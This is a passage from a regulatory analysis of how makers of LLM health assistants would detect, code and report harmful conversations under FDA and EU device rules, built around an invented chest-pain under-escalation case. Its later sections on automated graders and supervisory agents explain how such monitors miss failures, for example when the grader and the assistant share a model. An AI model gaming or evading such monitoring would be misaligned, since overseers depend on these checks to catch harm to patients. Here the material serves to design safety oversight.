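Now suppose the assistant told the user at turn 12 to call an ambulance, but the user went to bed. The US definition includes user error, so the startup can't dismiss the case by calling it user error. But a nurse who read the conversation could reasonably conclude that the assistant did not contribute to the harm, and the startup could keep that conclusion on file instead of submitting a report. In the EU, a mistake due to inattention or lack of knowledge is not an incident, although the manufacturer must record it.

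The answer changes if the instruction to call an ambulance came after four paragraphs about antacids, or if eight turns of reassurance had persuaded the user that nothing was wrong. EU law counts use error due to ergonomic features as an incident, and the Coordination Group includes software menus and other parts of the user interface among those features. A chat product's user interface consists largely of its replies, so it is reasonable, though untested, to treat their order, length and tone as ergonomic features. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2023-3* (2026) advises manufacturers not to close a case as user error before examining the design.

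Under either system, a harmful conversation may therefore have to be reported even if the user chose freely. This is sensible for an assistant whose whole purpose is to influence the user's choice.

### A poor answer within specification

An engineer can measure whether an infusion pump delivered fluid at its specified flow rate, but nobody can specify the correct reply to every possible sequence of messages. A manufacturer might instead specify an error rate, such as under-escalation in no more than 3% of emergencies. The chest-pain conversation could then fall within the permitted 3%, so it would not by itself show that the assistant failed to meet its specification.

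Whether the assistant malfunctioned makes no difference to the US report on the user's heart attack, because a device can contribute to an injury without malfunctioning. It matters when nobody knows of an injury. The startup could argue that a product with a 2% error rate meets its 3% specification and so has not malfunctioned. The labelling weakens that defence if it advertises that the assistant "tells you when to get emergency help", because that claim is also a performance specification, and the assistant failed to meet it in this conversation.

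The defence matters more in the EU, where the startup must identify an incident before it has to report, even after a death. The startup might argue that its known error rate is like a known side-effect, since Article 87 exempts expected side-effects that the manufacturer has documented and quantified (Advisera, *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*). The comparison fails because the Coordination Group defines a side-effect as an unwanted medical manifestation in the body during normal use, and a wrong recommendation is not one.

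The EU's separate regulation on diagnostic tests has a closer equivalent in Article 82, *Reporting of serious incidents and field safety corrective actions* (2017), which exempts "expected erroneous results" from individual reporting. Legislators did not put a similar exemption in the EU MDR, which suggests that a known error rate does not excuse manufacturers from reporting under that regulation, but they may not have had in mind software that answers patients' questions. Since manufacturers must report when in doubt, the startup should treat a missed emergency as an incident however well its assistant performs on average.

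Specifications also give companies a reason to be vague. A company that promises its assistant will recognize the warning signs of a heart attack gives everyone a standard for judging its failures. The US definition limits the advantage of vagueness by including performance "as intended", but a reviewer would still have less to go on if the company promised only "helpful health information".

### Whether a stored transcript makes the company aware

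The user may never tell anyone about the assistant, in which case the only evidence is the conversation on the startup's server, among millions of others. Whether the 30- or 15-day reporting period has started depends on what it means for a company to be aware.

Under the US rule, storing a transcript doesn't by itself make the company aware of what it contains, because the definition of awareness requires an employee to acquire the information. The rule gives some support to the opposite reading, since a manufacturer's report must include "any information in your possession". But that phrase determines what a report must contain, not when the duty to file one begins. Once the daughter's email arrives, the startup must include the transcript in its report. Counting every stored transcript as known would also put the company in breach 30 days after each missed emergency, even if it had no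 practical way of finding them all.

The opposite reading, that awareness begins only when a person reads the transcript, fits the wording better but rewards companies for not looking. Part 803 limits this by requiring manufacturers to have internal systems for the "timely and effective identification" of events that may be reportable. The startup could therefore be in breach for having no way to find harmful conversations, even if no reporting deadline had started. How much searching this requires is unclear, and an inspector might accept a good complaints process.

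Before anyone reads a stored conversation, an automated grader may check it. The grader is a model that marks conversations that seem to contain a defined failure. The Coordination Group acknowledges that complaints can come from a manufacturer's own routine monitoring. If an employee opens a marked conversation and sees a missed emergency, the EU deadline has clearly started. If the grader put the conversation in a queue three weeks ago and nobody has opened it, the startup can say that no employee knew. An authority could reply that the startup built the queue to inform its employees, so someone received the information when the conversation entered the queue. The authority's argument seems better to me in principle, but neither the US rule nor the EU guide settles the question.

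In the EU, if a contractor handles the startup's complaints and incidents, the contractor's awareness counts as the startup's. If the foundation model supplier's staff read the conversation while checking for misuse, the startup would not necessarily count as aware, unless the supplier also handles its complaints and incidents.

Users can also complain to the assistant itself. Someone might return a week later and type, "You told me it was reflux and I ended up in hospital." The Coordination Group, following ISO 13485, describes a complaint as a written, electronic or oral communication that alleges a deficiency in a device. A chat message seems to qualify, but it may reach only the language model, so the manufacturer needs to detect such messages and send them to its complaints staff.

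Most transcripts don't show what happened to the user afterward. An employee who reads the chest-pain conversation up to turn 12 learns that the assistant missed an emergency, but not that the user had a heart attack. The actual-injury part of the US test is then of little use, and whether the conversation must be reported depends on the definition of malfunction. The EU's "might have led" wording is better suited to transcripts.

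### A draft rule for whole conversations

The following draft is a proposal, not a statement of the law. A manufacturer could use it for the standardized review procedure that Part 803 already requires, or a regulator could adapt it as guidance.

1. **Unit.** Review all messages about the same health problem together, including earlier sessions that the company can lawfully link.
2. **Failure.** Count a conversation as a failure if the final advice was less urgent than the facts required. The facts include everything the user had disclosed and anything a competent triage nurse would have asked. Also count dangerous instructions or encouragement at any point, unless the assistant corrected them before the user could act.
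3. **Seriousness.** Report a failure if the user died or suffered serious harm. If the outcome is unknown, report it if following the advice could have led to death or serious harm in someone with the same symptoms.
4. **Influence.** Assume that the advice influenced the user unless there is evidence that it did not.
5. **Awareness.** Start the deadline when an employee or contractor reads the conversation, or five work days after a grader or a user's message marks it as a possible failure, whichever comes first.
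6. **Form.** Report each known death or serious injury individually. Combine failures with unknown outcomes in a monthly report, sorted by type of failure and model version, with the total number of conversations.

The chest-pain conversation is reportable under the draft as soon as a reviewer reads it, even if the daughter never writes. The second clause requires the reviewer to judge the advice at turn 12 against everything the user had disclosed, and also lets the reviewer fault the assistant for not asking about the tightness.

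The draft also distinguishes some cases that would be misclassified under a simpler rule. If the assistant advises calling an ambulance at turn 5 but agrees at turn 8 that the cause is probably stomach acid, the conversation is a failure because the final advice was wrong. If the assistant recommends rest for a sprained ankle that turns out to be broken, the result might be painful but would rarely meet the seriousness clause. Advice to go to hospital for heartburn would not normally be reported individually either, though the company should track such over-escalation.

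#### Too many reports

An example with invented figures shows how many reports the draft could produce. Suppose a large assistant has a million conversations a month, of which 10,000 involve an emergency, and it under-escalates 2% of those, or 200. An automated grader finds 180 of the 200 but also wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations, or about 10,000.

If every marked conversation went to the regulator, more than 98% of the reports would be wrong. The draft requires a report only for a failure, so people have to review the marked conversations first. At five minutes each, the review would take about 850 hours a month, which is full-time work for between five and six clinicians. This is a substantial cost, but a company with a million health conversations a month can probably afford it.

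The review would leave about 180 real failures, most with no known outcome. The draft combines them because individual reports would repeat the same information 180 times. The manufacturer would need permission to do this. Part 803 allows the FDA to grant variances, including less frequent reporting, and the EU MDR provides for periodic summary reports on similar incidents if the authority agrees. Without such permission, every case that met the legal test would need its own report within the normal deadline.

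#### Too few reports

In the same example, the grader misses 20 under-escalated emergencies a month, and the draft has no way of finding them. The draft also fails when a user never mentions the decisive symptom and no reasonable nurse would have asked about it, because the transcript looks fine even if the user dies.

Clinicians will also disagree about some of the 180, as they did in OpenAI's reviews of mental health conversations. If the startup reports only when both reviewers see a failure, it will leave out many borderline cases. For possible emergencies, it would be safer to report when either reviewer sees a failure, since a report is not an admission and the startup can correct it later.

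The awareness clause is the easiest to abuse. A company that runs no grader has no marked conversations to start the five-day countdown, so it could have fewer deadlines than a more careful competitor. To prevent this, the draft would need to require a minimum amount of active searching, such as having clinicians read a random sample of conversations each month.

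## Filing device reports and reading the databases

Once the startup decides it must report the chest-pain conversation, it has to fit twelve turns of dialogue into a form the FDA designed mainly for equipment. The words and codes it chooses will determine whether anyone searching the FDA's records can find and understand the case.

### What a device report contains

Manufacturers report to the FDA on Form 3500A. The form has fields for the patient (such as age, sex and medical history), the event (its date, outcome and a written description) and the device (such as brand name, manufacturer and model number). The manufacturer also adds its evaluation of what happened. The form has no field for a conversation, so the manufacturer has to include the conversation in the written description.

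Importers and hospitals use the same form. In *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*, the FDA encourages patients, relatives and doctors to report voluntarily through MedWatch, its safety reporting program, using the shorter Form 3500. The daughter could therefore have written to the FDA as well as to the startup. Few people report voluntarily. Of 266 reports about machine learning devices that researchers gathered, manufacturers had filed 241, hospitals and similar facilities had filed 11, and only 14 were voluntary.

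### Coding a conversation

Regulators can't easily count free text, so the form also requires standard codes. They come from the IMDRF's adverse event terminology, which regulators call N43. Boldrick and Pugh (2024), in *Global Medical Device Adverse Event Coding*, trace it back to guidance from 2006. According to FDA's *MDR Adverse Event Codes*, each of the agency's own codes now corresponds to a single IMDRF code. (In that title, MDR means medical device report, not the EU regulation.)

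The terminology has seven groups of codes, which cover the device problem, the component involved, the patient's signs or conditions, the effect on the patient's health, the type of investigation, its findings and its conclusion. Within each group, the codes run from general to specific. For example, "False Negative Result" (A090803) comes under "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings" (A0908), so a regulator can count events at either level.

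In a coding guide published in February, the IMDRF (2026) tells reporters to include at least one code from every group. The guide has fallback codes for missing information, such as "Insufficient Device Problem Information", so a manufacturer can submit a "fully and correctly coded" report even if it knows only the name of the device.

#### The codes for AI

In one of the guide's worked examples, AI software that checks chest X-rays fails to flag pneumonia in a 73-year-old with a chronic lung disease, and the delay puts the patient in intensive care. The manufacturer finds that its training data included too few elderly patients with other illnesses. The guide codes the device problem as a false negative result and the health effects as misdiagnosis, delayed diagnosis, delayed treatment and worsening disease.

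The example also uses two codes specific to AI. C1010 marks a finding that there was a problem in the AI's training or validation, and D19 marks a conclusion that this process caused the event. Both would suit the chest-pain case if the startup found that it had never tested its assistant on symptoms that users reveal bit by bit. If the cause was a badly worded system instruction (a hidden instruction that tells the model how to behave) or a fault that began when the supplier replaced the foundation model, the startup would have to use a broader conclusion instead, such as device design (D01).

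Both AI codes describe causes, which a manufacturer usually learns late or never. The guide uses only a general code for the problem the user experienced. Early in the year, the IMDRF (2026) released the latest version of the terminology, which revised 43 device problem codes but added none.

"False Negative Result" is also the closest match for the chest-pain conversation, since the assistant failed to flag an emergency. But the same code covers a laboratory test that misses a virus, so someone counting under-escalation by health assistants could not pick out those cases by code alone.

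The startup could also justify other codes. "Computer Software Problem" suggests a bug, while "Use of Device Problem" points to the user. "Adverse Event Without Identified Device or Use Problem" would suit a company that believes its assistant worked as designed. That last code appeared 72,988 times from late April to late August 2026 in openFDA, the agency's public data service, compared with 11,850 times for "Computer Software Problem". If two companies chose different codes for the same kind of conversation, a search for either code would miss the other company's reports.

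#### The completed report

The startup's first report is due before it is likely to have finished its investigation. A careful version might look like this.

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Patient | Aged 58, takes blood pressure tablets |
| Type of event | Serious injury |
| Device | Brand name, manufacturer, model number |
| Device problem | False Negative Result (A090803) |
| Component | Computer Software (G02008) |
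| Signs or conditions | The code for a heart attack |
| Health impact | Misdiagnosis (F13), Delay to Diagnosis (F04), Delay to Treatment (F05) |
| Type of investigation | Event History Log Review (B24), Analysis of Information Provided by User/Third Party (B15) |
| Findings | Results Pending (C21) |
| Conclusion | Not Yet Available (D16) |
| Description | "A 58-year-old asked the assistant about indigestion, then mentioned chest tightness on the stairs and, later, an aching left arm. The assistant recommended an antacid and a routine appointment. The user had a heart attack that night, with permanent damage to the heart muscle. The user's daughter sent screenshots." |

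The startup should not code the chest tightness, because the IMDRF's guide excludes symptoms that existed before the event. Whether to code the heart attack is less clear, since the assistant did not cause the blocked artery. But in the guide's X-ray example, a software failure delayed treatment and made the patient's pneumonia worse, and the guide codes the pneumonia. The startup can follow that precedent and code the heart attack.

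This description is accurate but omits most of what an investigator would want. It leaves out that the assistant reassured the user at turn 8, and that it answered a question about the tightness without asking whether rest relieved it. A less forthcoming company might write only that a user of its health information app had a heart attack and that the company found no malfunction. Readers of that report couldn't tell that the assistant had given bad advice.

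### From MAUDE to AEMS

The FDA publishes device reports with personal details removed. For decades it did so in MAUDE, the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database. On 11 March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which it intends to use for every kind of product it regulates. In its launch announcement, the FDA said it planned to add device reports to AEMS by the end of May. It put the cost of the seven older databases at about $37 million a year and expected to save about $120 million over five years.

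The FDA may not have finished moving device reports from MAUDE to AEMS. Chen (2026) wrote in June, in the manufacturers' guide *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)*, that all the historical data had moved. But *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026), published on 18 August, still drew on MAUDE for July's reports and described the database as updated monthly. MAUDE was evidently still in use well after the FDA's target date, and the agency does not appear to have announced its retirement. A search for reports about a health assistant should therefore cover both systems.

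AEMS should be easier to search than MAUDE. *A Medical Device Manufacturer's First Introduction to the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring* (Boldrick and Fitzgerald, 2026) notes that a MAUDE search covers only the previous ten years and returns at most 500 records. According to *Adverse Events Centralized*, an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, AEMS has device records going back to 1986 and charts that MAUDE lacked. The FDA also plans to publish reports in real time, so if a model update made an assistant more reassuring, outsiders might notice a cluster of reports within days.

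The duty to report has not changed, although Morgan Lewis notes that on 11 May the FDA announced it would stop supporting some country and event codes in electronic reports. The reports also have the same weaknesses as before. The FDA warns AEMS users that some reports are duplicate or incomplete, that nobody has verified the reports, that a report doesn't establish cause, and that the data cannot show how often an event occurs. Reed Smith, another law firm, notes that defence lawyers can use these caveats against experts who rely on the data in court.

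### What Europe makes public

The EU's counterpart is EUDAMED, a database of medical devices, the companies responsible for them and their certificates, with a separate module for vigilance. According to Chen, companies must register devices in it from 28 May 2026. The public can look up a registered device, its manufacturer and its certificates. The vigilance module was not among those that became mandatory on that date, and the EU, unlike the FDA, has not published individual serious incident reports.

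Under the EU MDR, the public is to have "appropriate levels of access" to vigilance data, but the regulation doesn't define "appropriate". It does require field safety notices, in which manufacturers tell users about corrective actions, to be public. A European considering the startup's assistant could therefore confirm that it had a certificate, and might find a notice if the company had corrected a fault, but could not look up how many missed heart attacks the startup had reported.

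### What researchers have found in the reports

The FDA did not record whether a device used machine learning, so the researchers who gathered the 266 reports compiled a list of 508 candidate devices from earlier publications and searched MAUDE for reports from January 2015 to October 2021. The reports involved only 25 devices, and 184 of the reports were about a single mammography product.

Most of these reports describe equipment trouble. Problems with the data going into the device, such as a scan that stopped midway, accounted for 82% of the 266 events, while 25 reports mainly concerned algorithm errors. Patients came to harm in 43 of the events.

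Mistakes in how people used the devices were rarer than problems with the devices themselves, but they more often involved harm (10 of 18 events, or 56%, compared with 33 of 248, or 13%). The numbers are small, and people may be more likely to report a mistake when it hurts someone. Still, the result is a reason for concern about health assistants, because a patient at home has to interpret the advice and act on it without help.

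In one report, similar to the chest-pain case, the user of an electrocardiogram device delayed seeking emergency care because of its results. In another, a user had a panic attack after a consumer device wrongly detected an irregular heartbeat. Over-escalation by a health assistant can cause similar harm. An anonymous report blamed insulin dosing software for lowering patients' blood sugar too aggressively and mentioned a death, but it described no specific event, and the manufacturer could not confirm any. An anonymous complaint about a health assistant would be just as hard to investigate if it didn't identify the conversation.

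Later studies had similar difficulty. A 2024 paper in *npj Digital Medicine* examined 429 reports about AI devices and classified 108 (25%) as possibly related to the AI and 148 (34%) as lacking enough information to tell. Cohen (2025) describes a broader assessment of reports on about 950 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2010 through 2023. That assessment concluded that the existing system is "insufficient for properly assessing the safety and effectiveness" of such devices.

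In a study of 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023, researchers could link reports to only 36 (5%). Those 36 had 489 reports: 458 of malfunctions, 30 of injuries and one of a death. Some of the other 655 devices may be very safe, and some may hardly be used. Others may have caused harm that nobody recognized or connected with the software.

None of these studies tests how well the reporting system works for conversational devices. They cover devices from before the FDA had authorized anything like a health chatbot, and there appears to be no analysis yet of reports about language-model devices. Some of the first such reports could be about UpDoc, which was cleared in December 2025.

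#### Recalls

Recall records can reveal faults that device reports miss, because a manufacturer can find and correct a fault that never led to a report. In the study of 691 devices, companies had recalled 40, some of them repeatedly, for a total of 113 recalls. Software problems caused 85 of these. Recalls were more common among devices with reports (14 of 36, or 39%) than among those without (26 of 655, or 4%), but nearly two-thirds of the recalled devices had no report that the researchers could link to them.

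A later study covered 950 AI devices that the FDA authorized through November 2024. MedTech Dive reported that 60 of them accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. The lead author, Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins, said that the "vast majority" of the recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials. Few AI devices have, so this doesn't prove that a trial would have caught the faults. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. If health assistants follow the same pattern, their first year on sale will deserve the closest attention.

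### Why the reports miss so much

A database of reports has no reliable count of users. Suppose the FDA holds 40 reports about one assistant and 10 about another. If the first assistant had ten million conversations and the second had 100,000, the rates are 4 and 100 reports per million conversations, so the product with fewer reports has a rate 25 times as high. Even with those figures, the comparison would be unfair if one company searched its logs for failures and the other waited for complaints, because the company that searched would file more reports and its product would look more dangerous.

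Duplicates distort the totals as well. The startup, the hospital and the daughter could each report the same heart attack. The FDA might then have three records with different dates and product names, and one might list the assistant only as an "AI app" without naming the company.

Summary reports can produce the opposite error. For years, the FDA let some manufacturers send quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports. It ended that program in 2019 but continued to allow summaries through exemptions that it did not make public. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a November study of these summaries, published in *The BMJ*. In 57% of them, the manufacturer had described an adverse event "without identified device or use problem", and in 38% it had chosen "insufficient information" for the device problem. The study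 also found that 11% were wrongly marked as covering only one event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

These findings suggest a problem with the draft rule in the previous section, which would let a company combine failures whose outcomes are unknown into a monthly report. A combined report on 180 missed emergencies would be of little use if it had only one vague description and a single code. The draft should therefore require a separate line for each conversation, with the date, codes and model version, and a total that the FDA can check against the number of lines.

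The other gaps arise before anyone starts a report. A radiologist can compare the software's result with the image, but a doctor treating someone who came to hospital late can't see what the assistant said and has only the patient's memory of the chat, if the patient mentions it at all.

Home users are in the best position to report, but many don't know they can. MedWatch takes reports of problems with medical devices, and users may not think of a chat app as one. They may also blame themselves for not calling an ambulance. Even a user who wants to report has to know which product gave the advice, and may name the company that supplied the model instead of the company that sold the assistant. A link to MedWatch inside the chat, with the product's name and version already filled in, would solve part of this problem at little cost.

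### Fields for a conversation

A better report would let an investigator reconstruct the conversation and compare it with others. The FDA could add the following fields for any device that converses with its users. The entries continue the invented case.

| Proposed field | Entry for the chest-pain case | What it would make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version and release date of the assistant and of the foundation model under it | Finding cases that began after the same update, including cases from other companies that use the same model |
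| System instructions | The text in force that day, including a line telling the assistant to avoid alarming users | Checking whether the company's own instructions encouraged the reassurance |
| Full transcript | All 12 turns, with the time of each message and any linked earlier sessions | Judging the last reply against everything the user had disclosed |
| Turn at which the failure began | First doubtful reply at turn 5, first clearly wrong reply at turn 12 | Separating failures that develop late from those in the first reply |
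| User action | Stayed at home after turn 12 and had a heart attack that night, according to the daughter | Estimating how far the advice delayed care |

The field for the conversation turn should accept two turn numbers because reviewers will often disagree about where a failure started. Recording both shows that disagreement instead of forcing a choice, and it avoids implying that the earlier mistake caused the later one.

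The user action field needs an "unknown" option that a company cannot confuse with "no harm". If companies left the field blank whenever the transcript ended too early to show what the user did, a researcher might count many missed emergencies as harmless.

The strongest objection to the transcript field is privacy. A conversation about chest pain can include the user's job, family and home town, so a neighbour might recognize them even with the name removed. AEMS uses AI tools to help with redaction, but a tool that misses one detail in a long dialogue could expose someone's medical history publicly within a day. It would be safer for the FDA to receive the full transcript and publish only a structured summary, with the codes and the turn numbers.

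Companies would also object to disclosing their system instructions, because competitors could copy them and other people could study them for ways around the safeguards. The FDA already withholds trade secrets when it releases device reports, so it could keep the instructions confidential. The public record might then show only whether the instructions had changed in the month before the event.

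The startup could already supply most of this information in the written description, but other people could not search it properly. Boldrick and Fitzgerald observe that only a fraction of the fields visible in a public MAUDE report are searchable. An investigator who wanted to find every under-escalation involving one foundation model would have to guess how each company had worded its description.

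New codes would help too, though they take time. The FDA no longer adds codes at manufacturers' request and instead refers manufacturers to the IMDRF, which received 380 change requests in its latest cycle and accepted 128, according to IMDRF's *Adverse Event Terminology* (2026). Requests are due by 1 September each year for publication the following March, according to the request form in IMDRF's *Adverse Events Terminology*. An under-escalation code proposed in December 2026 would therefore normally be published no earlier than March 2028.

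In the meantime, the IMDRF encourages manufacturers that need more detail to create their own codes beneath the official ones. The startup could add "under-escalation after scattered symptoms" and "under-escalation after reassurance" beneath "False Negative Result". It would use the official code in its reports to the FDA and its own codes to count failures internally.

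## Finding failures that nobody reports

Better forms and codes help only with cases that somebody reports. If the daughter had never written to the startup, nobody there would have read the chest-pain conversation. In active surveillance, the manufacturer searches for unreported failures itself. For a conversational assistant, that means keeping the right records, choosing which conversations to examine, judging them, and finding out what happened to the users afterward.

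### What advisers and commenters told the FDA

In November 2024, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts whose advice doesn't bind the agency, spent a day discussing how to monitor generative AI devices after they are sold. *Generative AI* (Craven, 2024), a news report on the meeting, lists periodic internal review of chat transcripts among the members' suggestions. Members also proposed random sampling and a central database of errors, sorted by severity. Such a database could include errors that harmed nobody. If three companies used the same foundation model and each saw two cases of its assistant dismissing chest pain, the database might reveal a pattern that none of them would notice alone.

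The FDA already had a precedent for requiring a monitoring plan. In April 2024 it authorized software that predicts sepsis, with a special control that requires manufacturers to manage the software's performance after launch. An official told the committee that its task was to work out what a good plan for generative AI would look like.

On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. *Request for Comments* (Newberger, 2025) quotes the agency's concern that retrospective tests and static benchmarks "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The agency wanted to hear about methods already in use at scale. It also asked how to balance human and automated review, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Stakeholder Feedback on AI-Enabled Medical Device Performance* (2025). Newberger questioned what legal authority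 the FDA would have to require monitoring of devices it had already authorized without that requirement.

Researchers at Stanford, the University of Texas at Austin and Carnegie Mellon offered one answer, focusing mainly on chatbots that people use as therapists. Stanford HAI's *Response to FDA's Request for Comment on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) recommends that developers let outsiders test the same version that users get, and that a trusted third party evaluate these products. This would make regulators less dependent on a company's own account. But outside testers would learn only how the assistant answers them, not how it fails in conversations with patients, which would still be in the company's logs.

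The committee met again on 6 November 2025 to discuss a hypothetical prescription chatbot for depression. FDA's meeting summary, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), reports that members wanted companies to watch for declining performance, overuse and gradual expansion beyond the product's purpose. They also wanted clear ways for patients and clinicians to report harm. According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), monitoring should mirror the evidence collected before sale. For example, a company that measured symptoms of depression in its trial would keep measuring them in patients who use the product.

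In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA reduced these ideas to three methods: re-benchmarking, which repeats a fixed set of tests on the deployed product; having independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations; and monitoring for drift. Innolitics reported that the FDA also asked whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the work. Each method finds different failures, so a manufacturer would need a combination.

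### What to log

A reviewer needs to see everything that shaped a reply and everything that appeared on the user's screen. Besides the messages, model version and system instructions, the log should include any documents the assistant looked up, any notes it kept from earlier chats, the output of its safety filters, and any buttons or banners the app displayed. Suppose the startup's app displayed a red "call an ambulance" banner beside the reply at turn 12. A reviewer who saw only the text would judge the product too harshly, and would also miss the fault if the banner should have appeared but didn't.

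The FDA warned the committee in 2024 that device makers may be unable to see or control the data for the foundation model they use. A startup that rents its model can at least record the version identifier that its supplier returns with each reply.

Part 803 requires manufacturers to keep their files on reportable events for at least two years, but it sets no period for ordinary conversations. Deleting them after 30 days would protect privacy, but the family of someone who spent weeks in hospital might not look through the person's phone until the startup could no longer retrieve the conversation. A reasonable compromise would be to keep full conversations for six months, then delete all except confirmed failures, complaints and a random sample without names or other identifying details. The startup could keep monthly counts for each model version indefinitely.

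### Complaints inside the chat

Grace Cordovano, a patient advocate, told the 2024 meeting that patients should have a structured way to report errors in AI output, according to the FDA's minutes. An assistant can offer this through a button in the app marked "I had a health problem after this advice". When someone presses it, the app should first check whether they need urgent help. It can then ask what happened, where they went for care and whether staff may contact them. The app should automatically attach the conversation and send the report to a person, since a model that misinterpreted the symptoms could also misinterpret the complaint.

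Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a poor substitute. The user in the chest-pain conversation asked for reassurance at turn 8, got it, and might well have rated that reply highly. If an update made the assistant more reassuring, its satisfaction scores and its rate of under-escalation could both rise.

Doctors also need a way to report failures. A patient in the emergency department could show the doctor a code in the app that opens a short form already linked to the conversation. The doctor would not have to work out which company made the product, and the company would get a diagnosis along with the complaint.

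### Choosing which conversations to read

In a trial, staff can read every conversation. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth told the 2025 meeting that his team monitored all messages in near real time during a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, and stepped in when necessary. Surgeons also reviewed every conversation in RecovryAI's study. If a service had a million conversations a month and each took five minutes to review, reading them all would take about 83,000 hours a month, the full-time work of about 520 clinicians.

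Reviewing a random sample of whole conversations is the simplest way to estimate how often failures occur, but the sample must be large. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of finding no failures in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 5% when *n* ≈ 3/*p*. So if reviewers find no failures in *n* conversations, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 conversations with no failures, the rate could still be as high as one in 333. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 reviews with no failures, or 2,500 hours at five minutes each.

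That figure assumes that reviewers would catch any failure and that they find none. If they miss a fifth of failures, the startup needs 37,500 clean reviews to support the same claim. If they miss nothing but find one failure, it needs about 47,000 reviews.

Weighted sampling finds more failures for the same effort. The startup reads a larger share of the conversations where failures are likely, such as long ones and those that mention emergency symptoms, self-harm, pregnancy or drug doses. It might also read more of those in which the user kept asking for reassurance or came back within two days with the same problem. The search has to cover the whole conversation and allow for different wording, because the user with the heart attack wrote about tightness on the stairs and never used the words "chest pain".

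The following figures are invented. They compare two ways of reading 3,000 conversations out of a million, of which 500 contain a failure.

| Group | Conversations | Failures | Random sample: read | Random sample: expected failures | Weighted sample: read | Weighted sample: expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency symptoms | 20,000 | 200 | 60 | 0.6 | 1,500 | 15 |
| Other long conversations | 80,000 | 160 | 240 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 2 |
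| Everything else | 900,000 | 140 | 2,700 | 0.4 | 500 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 500 | 3,000 | 1.5 | 3,000 | 17 |

The weighted sample contains about 11 times as many failures. But the startup can't report 17 in 3,000 as its failure rate, because that would overstate the true rate by the same factor. It has to calculate a rate for each group and multiply it by the group's size. That gives 200 failures in the first group and 160 in the second. In the third, reviewers would probably find none in 500 conversations, which is consistent with anything from zero to 5,400 failures in the whole group. Weighted sampling therefore helps reviewers discover what goes wrong, but a claim about overall safety still needs a large random sample.

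### Automated graders

Monitoring generative AI on a large scale has become more practical since the 2024 meeting, where Dale Webster of Google said it was slow, costly and hard to automate because the output needed human judgement. In Jamil and Schmitt's self-treatment experiments, an automated grader flagged nearly as many conversations as physicians did, though not necessarily the same ones. A grader can also check every conversation, which no team of clinicians could do.

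Most of its flags will be false alarms, as in the earlier reporting example, because serious failures are rare. Suppose one conversation in 2,000 contains a failure, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. In other words, it flags 90% of the conversations that contain a failure and correctly passes 99% of those that don't. Out of a million conversations:

- 500 contain a failure, and the grader flags 450 of them;
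- 999,500 do not, and the grader wrongly flags 9,995 of them;
- clinicians receive 10,445 flagged conversations, of which 4.3% are real failures.

Reading all the flagged conversations would take about 870 hours. If a second round of grading kept 95% of the real failures and rejected 90% of the false alarms, clinicians would receive about 1,430 conversations, 30% of which would contain real failures. Reading these would take about 120 hours, but the second round would miss another 22 or so failures.

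This arithmetic works only if the second grader makes different mistakes from the first. Two graders built on the same model would probably misjudge the same conversations. The same problem arises if the grader and the assistant share a model. A model that attributes an aching arm after shopping to muscle strain may give that advice as the assistant and then approve it as the grader.

Under the principles for testing before sale in the FDA's discussion paper, human experts who judge a device's answers should be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. Innolitics notes that the same expectation would apply to a language model acting as the expert. Using another company's model is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't guarantee independence, because models from different companies are trained on much of the same text.

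#### Checking the grader

Innolitics has proposed having a second model check the grader and having people audit the grader's decisions, with an acceptance rate above 95%. When failures are rare, a high acceptance rate doesn't show that the grader catches them. With one failure in 2,000 conversations, a grader that never flagged anything would be right 99.95% of the time, so the startup has to measure sensitivity separately.

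Rereading conversations that the grader passed is an inefficient way to measure how often it misses failures. In the example, the 989,555 conversations it passed include 50 failures, so a clinician would have to read nearly 20,000, on average, to find one. Testing the grader with planted failures takes less work. If clinicians write 200 bad conversations and the grader flags 180, its sensitivity to failures like these is probably between 85% and 93%. This estimate may be too favourable, though, because clinicians can plant only the kinds of failure they have thought of.

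Failures discovered some other way are more informative than planted ones. Suppose the startup confirms 20 failures from complaints and hospital records, and the grader had flagged only 12 of them. The grader's real sensitivity would then be nearer 60% than 90%. If it found 450 failures in total, the true number would be about 450 ÷ 0.6, or 750. With only 20 cases, the range is wide, from roughly 560 to 1,250. The estimate may also be too low, because people complain about the worst failures, which a grader may find easiest to spot. Even so, the startup would learn that its grader was missing far more failures than the test with planted failures suggested.

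#### Grading during the conversation

A supervisory agent could also check a reply before the user sees it. In the Therabot trial, when a message suggested a crisis, software flagged it and offered ways to get help, while staff still reviewed everything. A similar agent might have stopped the startup's assistant from recommending an antacid at turn 12.

That is the only form of grading that helps the person in the conversation, but its false alarms reach users too. An agent with 99% specificity would wrongly interrupt about 10,000 of the million conversations. Telling each of those users to call an ambulance would cause a great deal of over-escalation. Having the assistant ask another question, such as whether the tightness eases with rest, would do much less damage. The startup should log every intervention, because a rising number could mean that the underlying assistant is getting worse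 even though users still receive safe replies.

### How clinicians judge a conversation

Radiology shows what expert review can measure. Nina Kottler of Radiology Partners, a US radiology practice, told the committee about a study in which a panel of radiologists reviewed 3,000 reports drafted by generative AI. They found clinically significant errors in 4.8% of the AI's conclusions. After a radiologist had edited the drafts in the normal course of work, the error rate was 1%. (The FDA's minutes also give it as 0.5%.)

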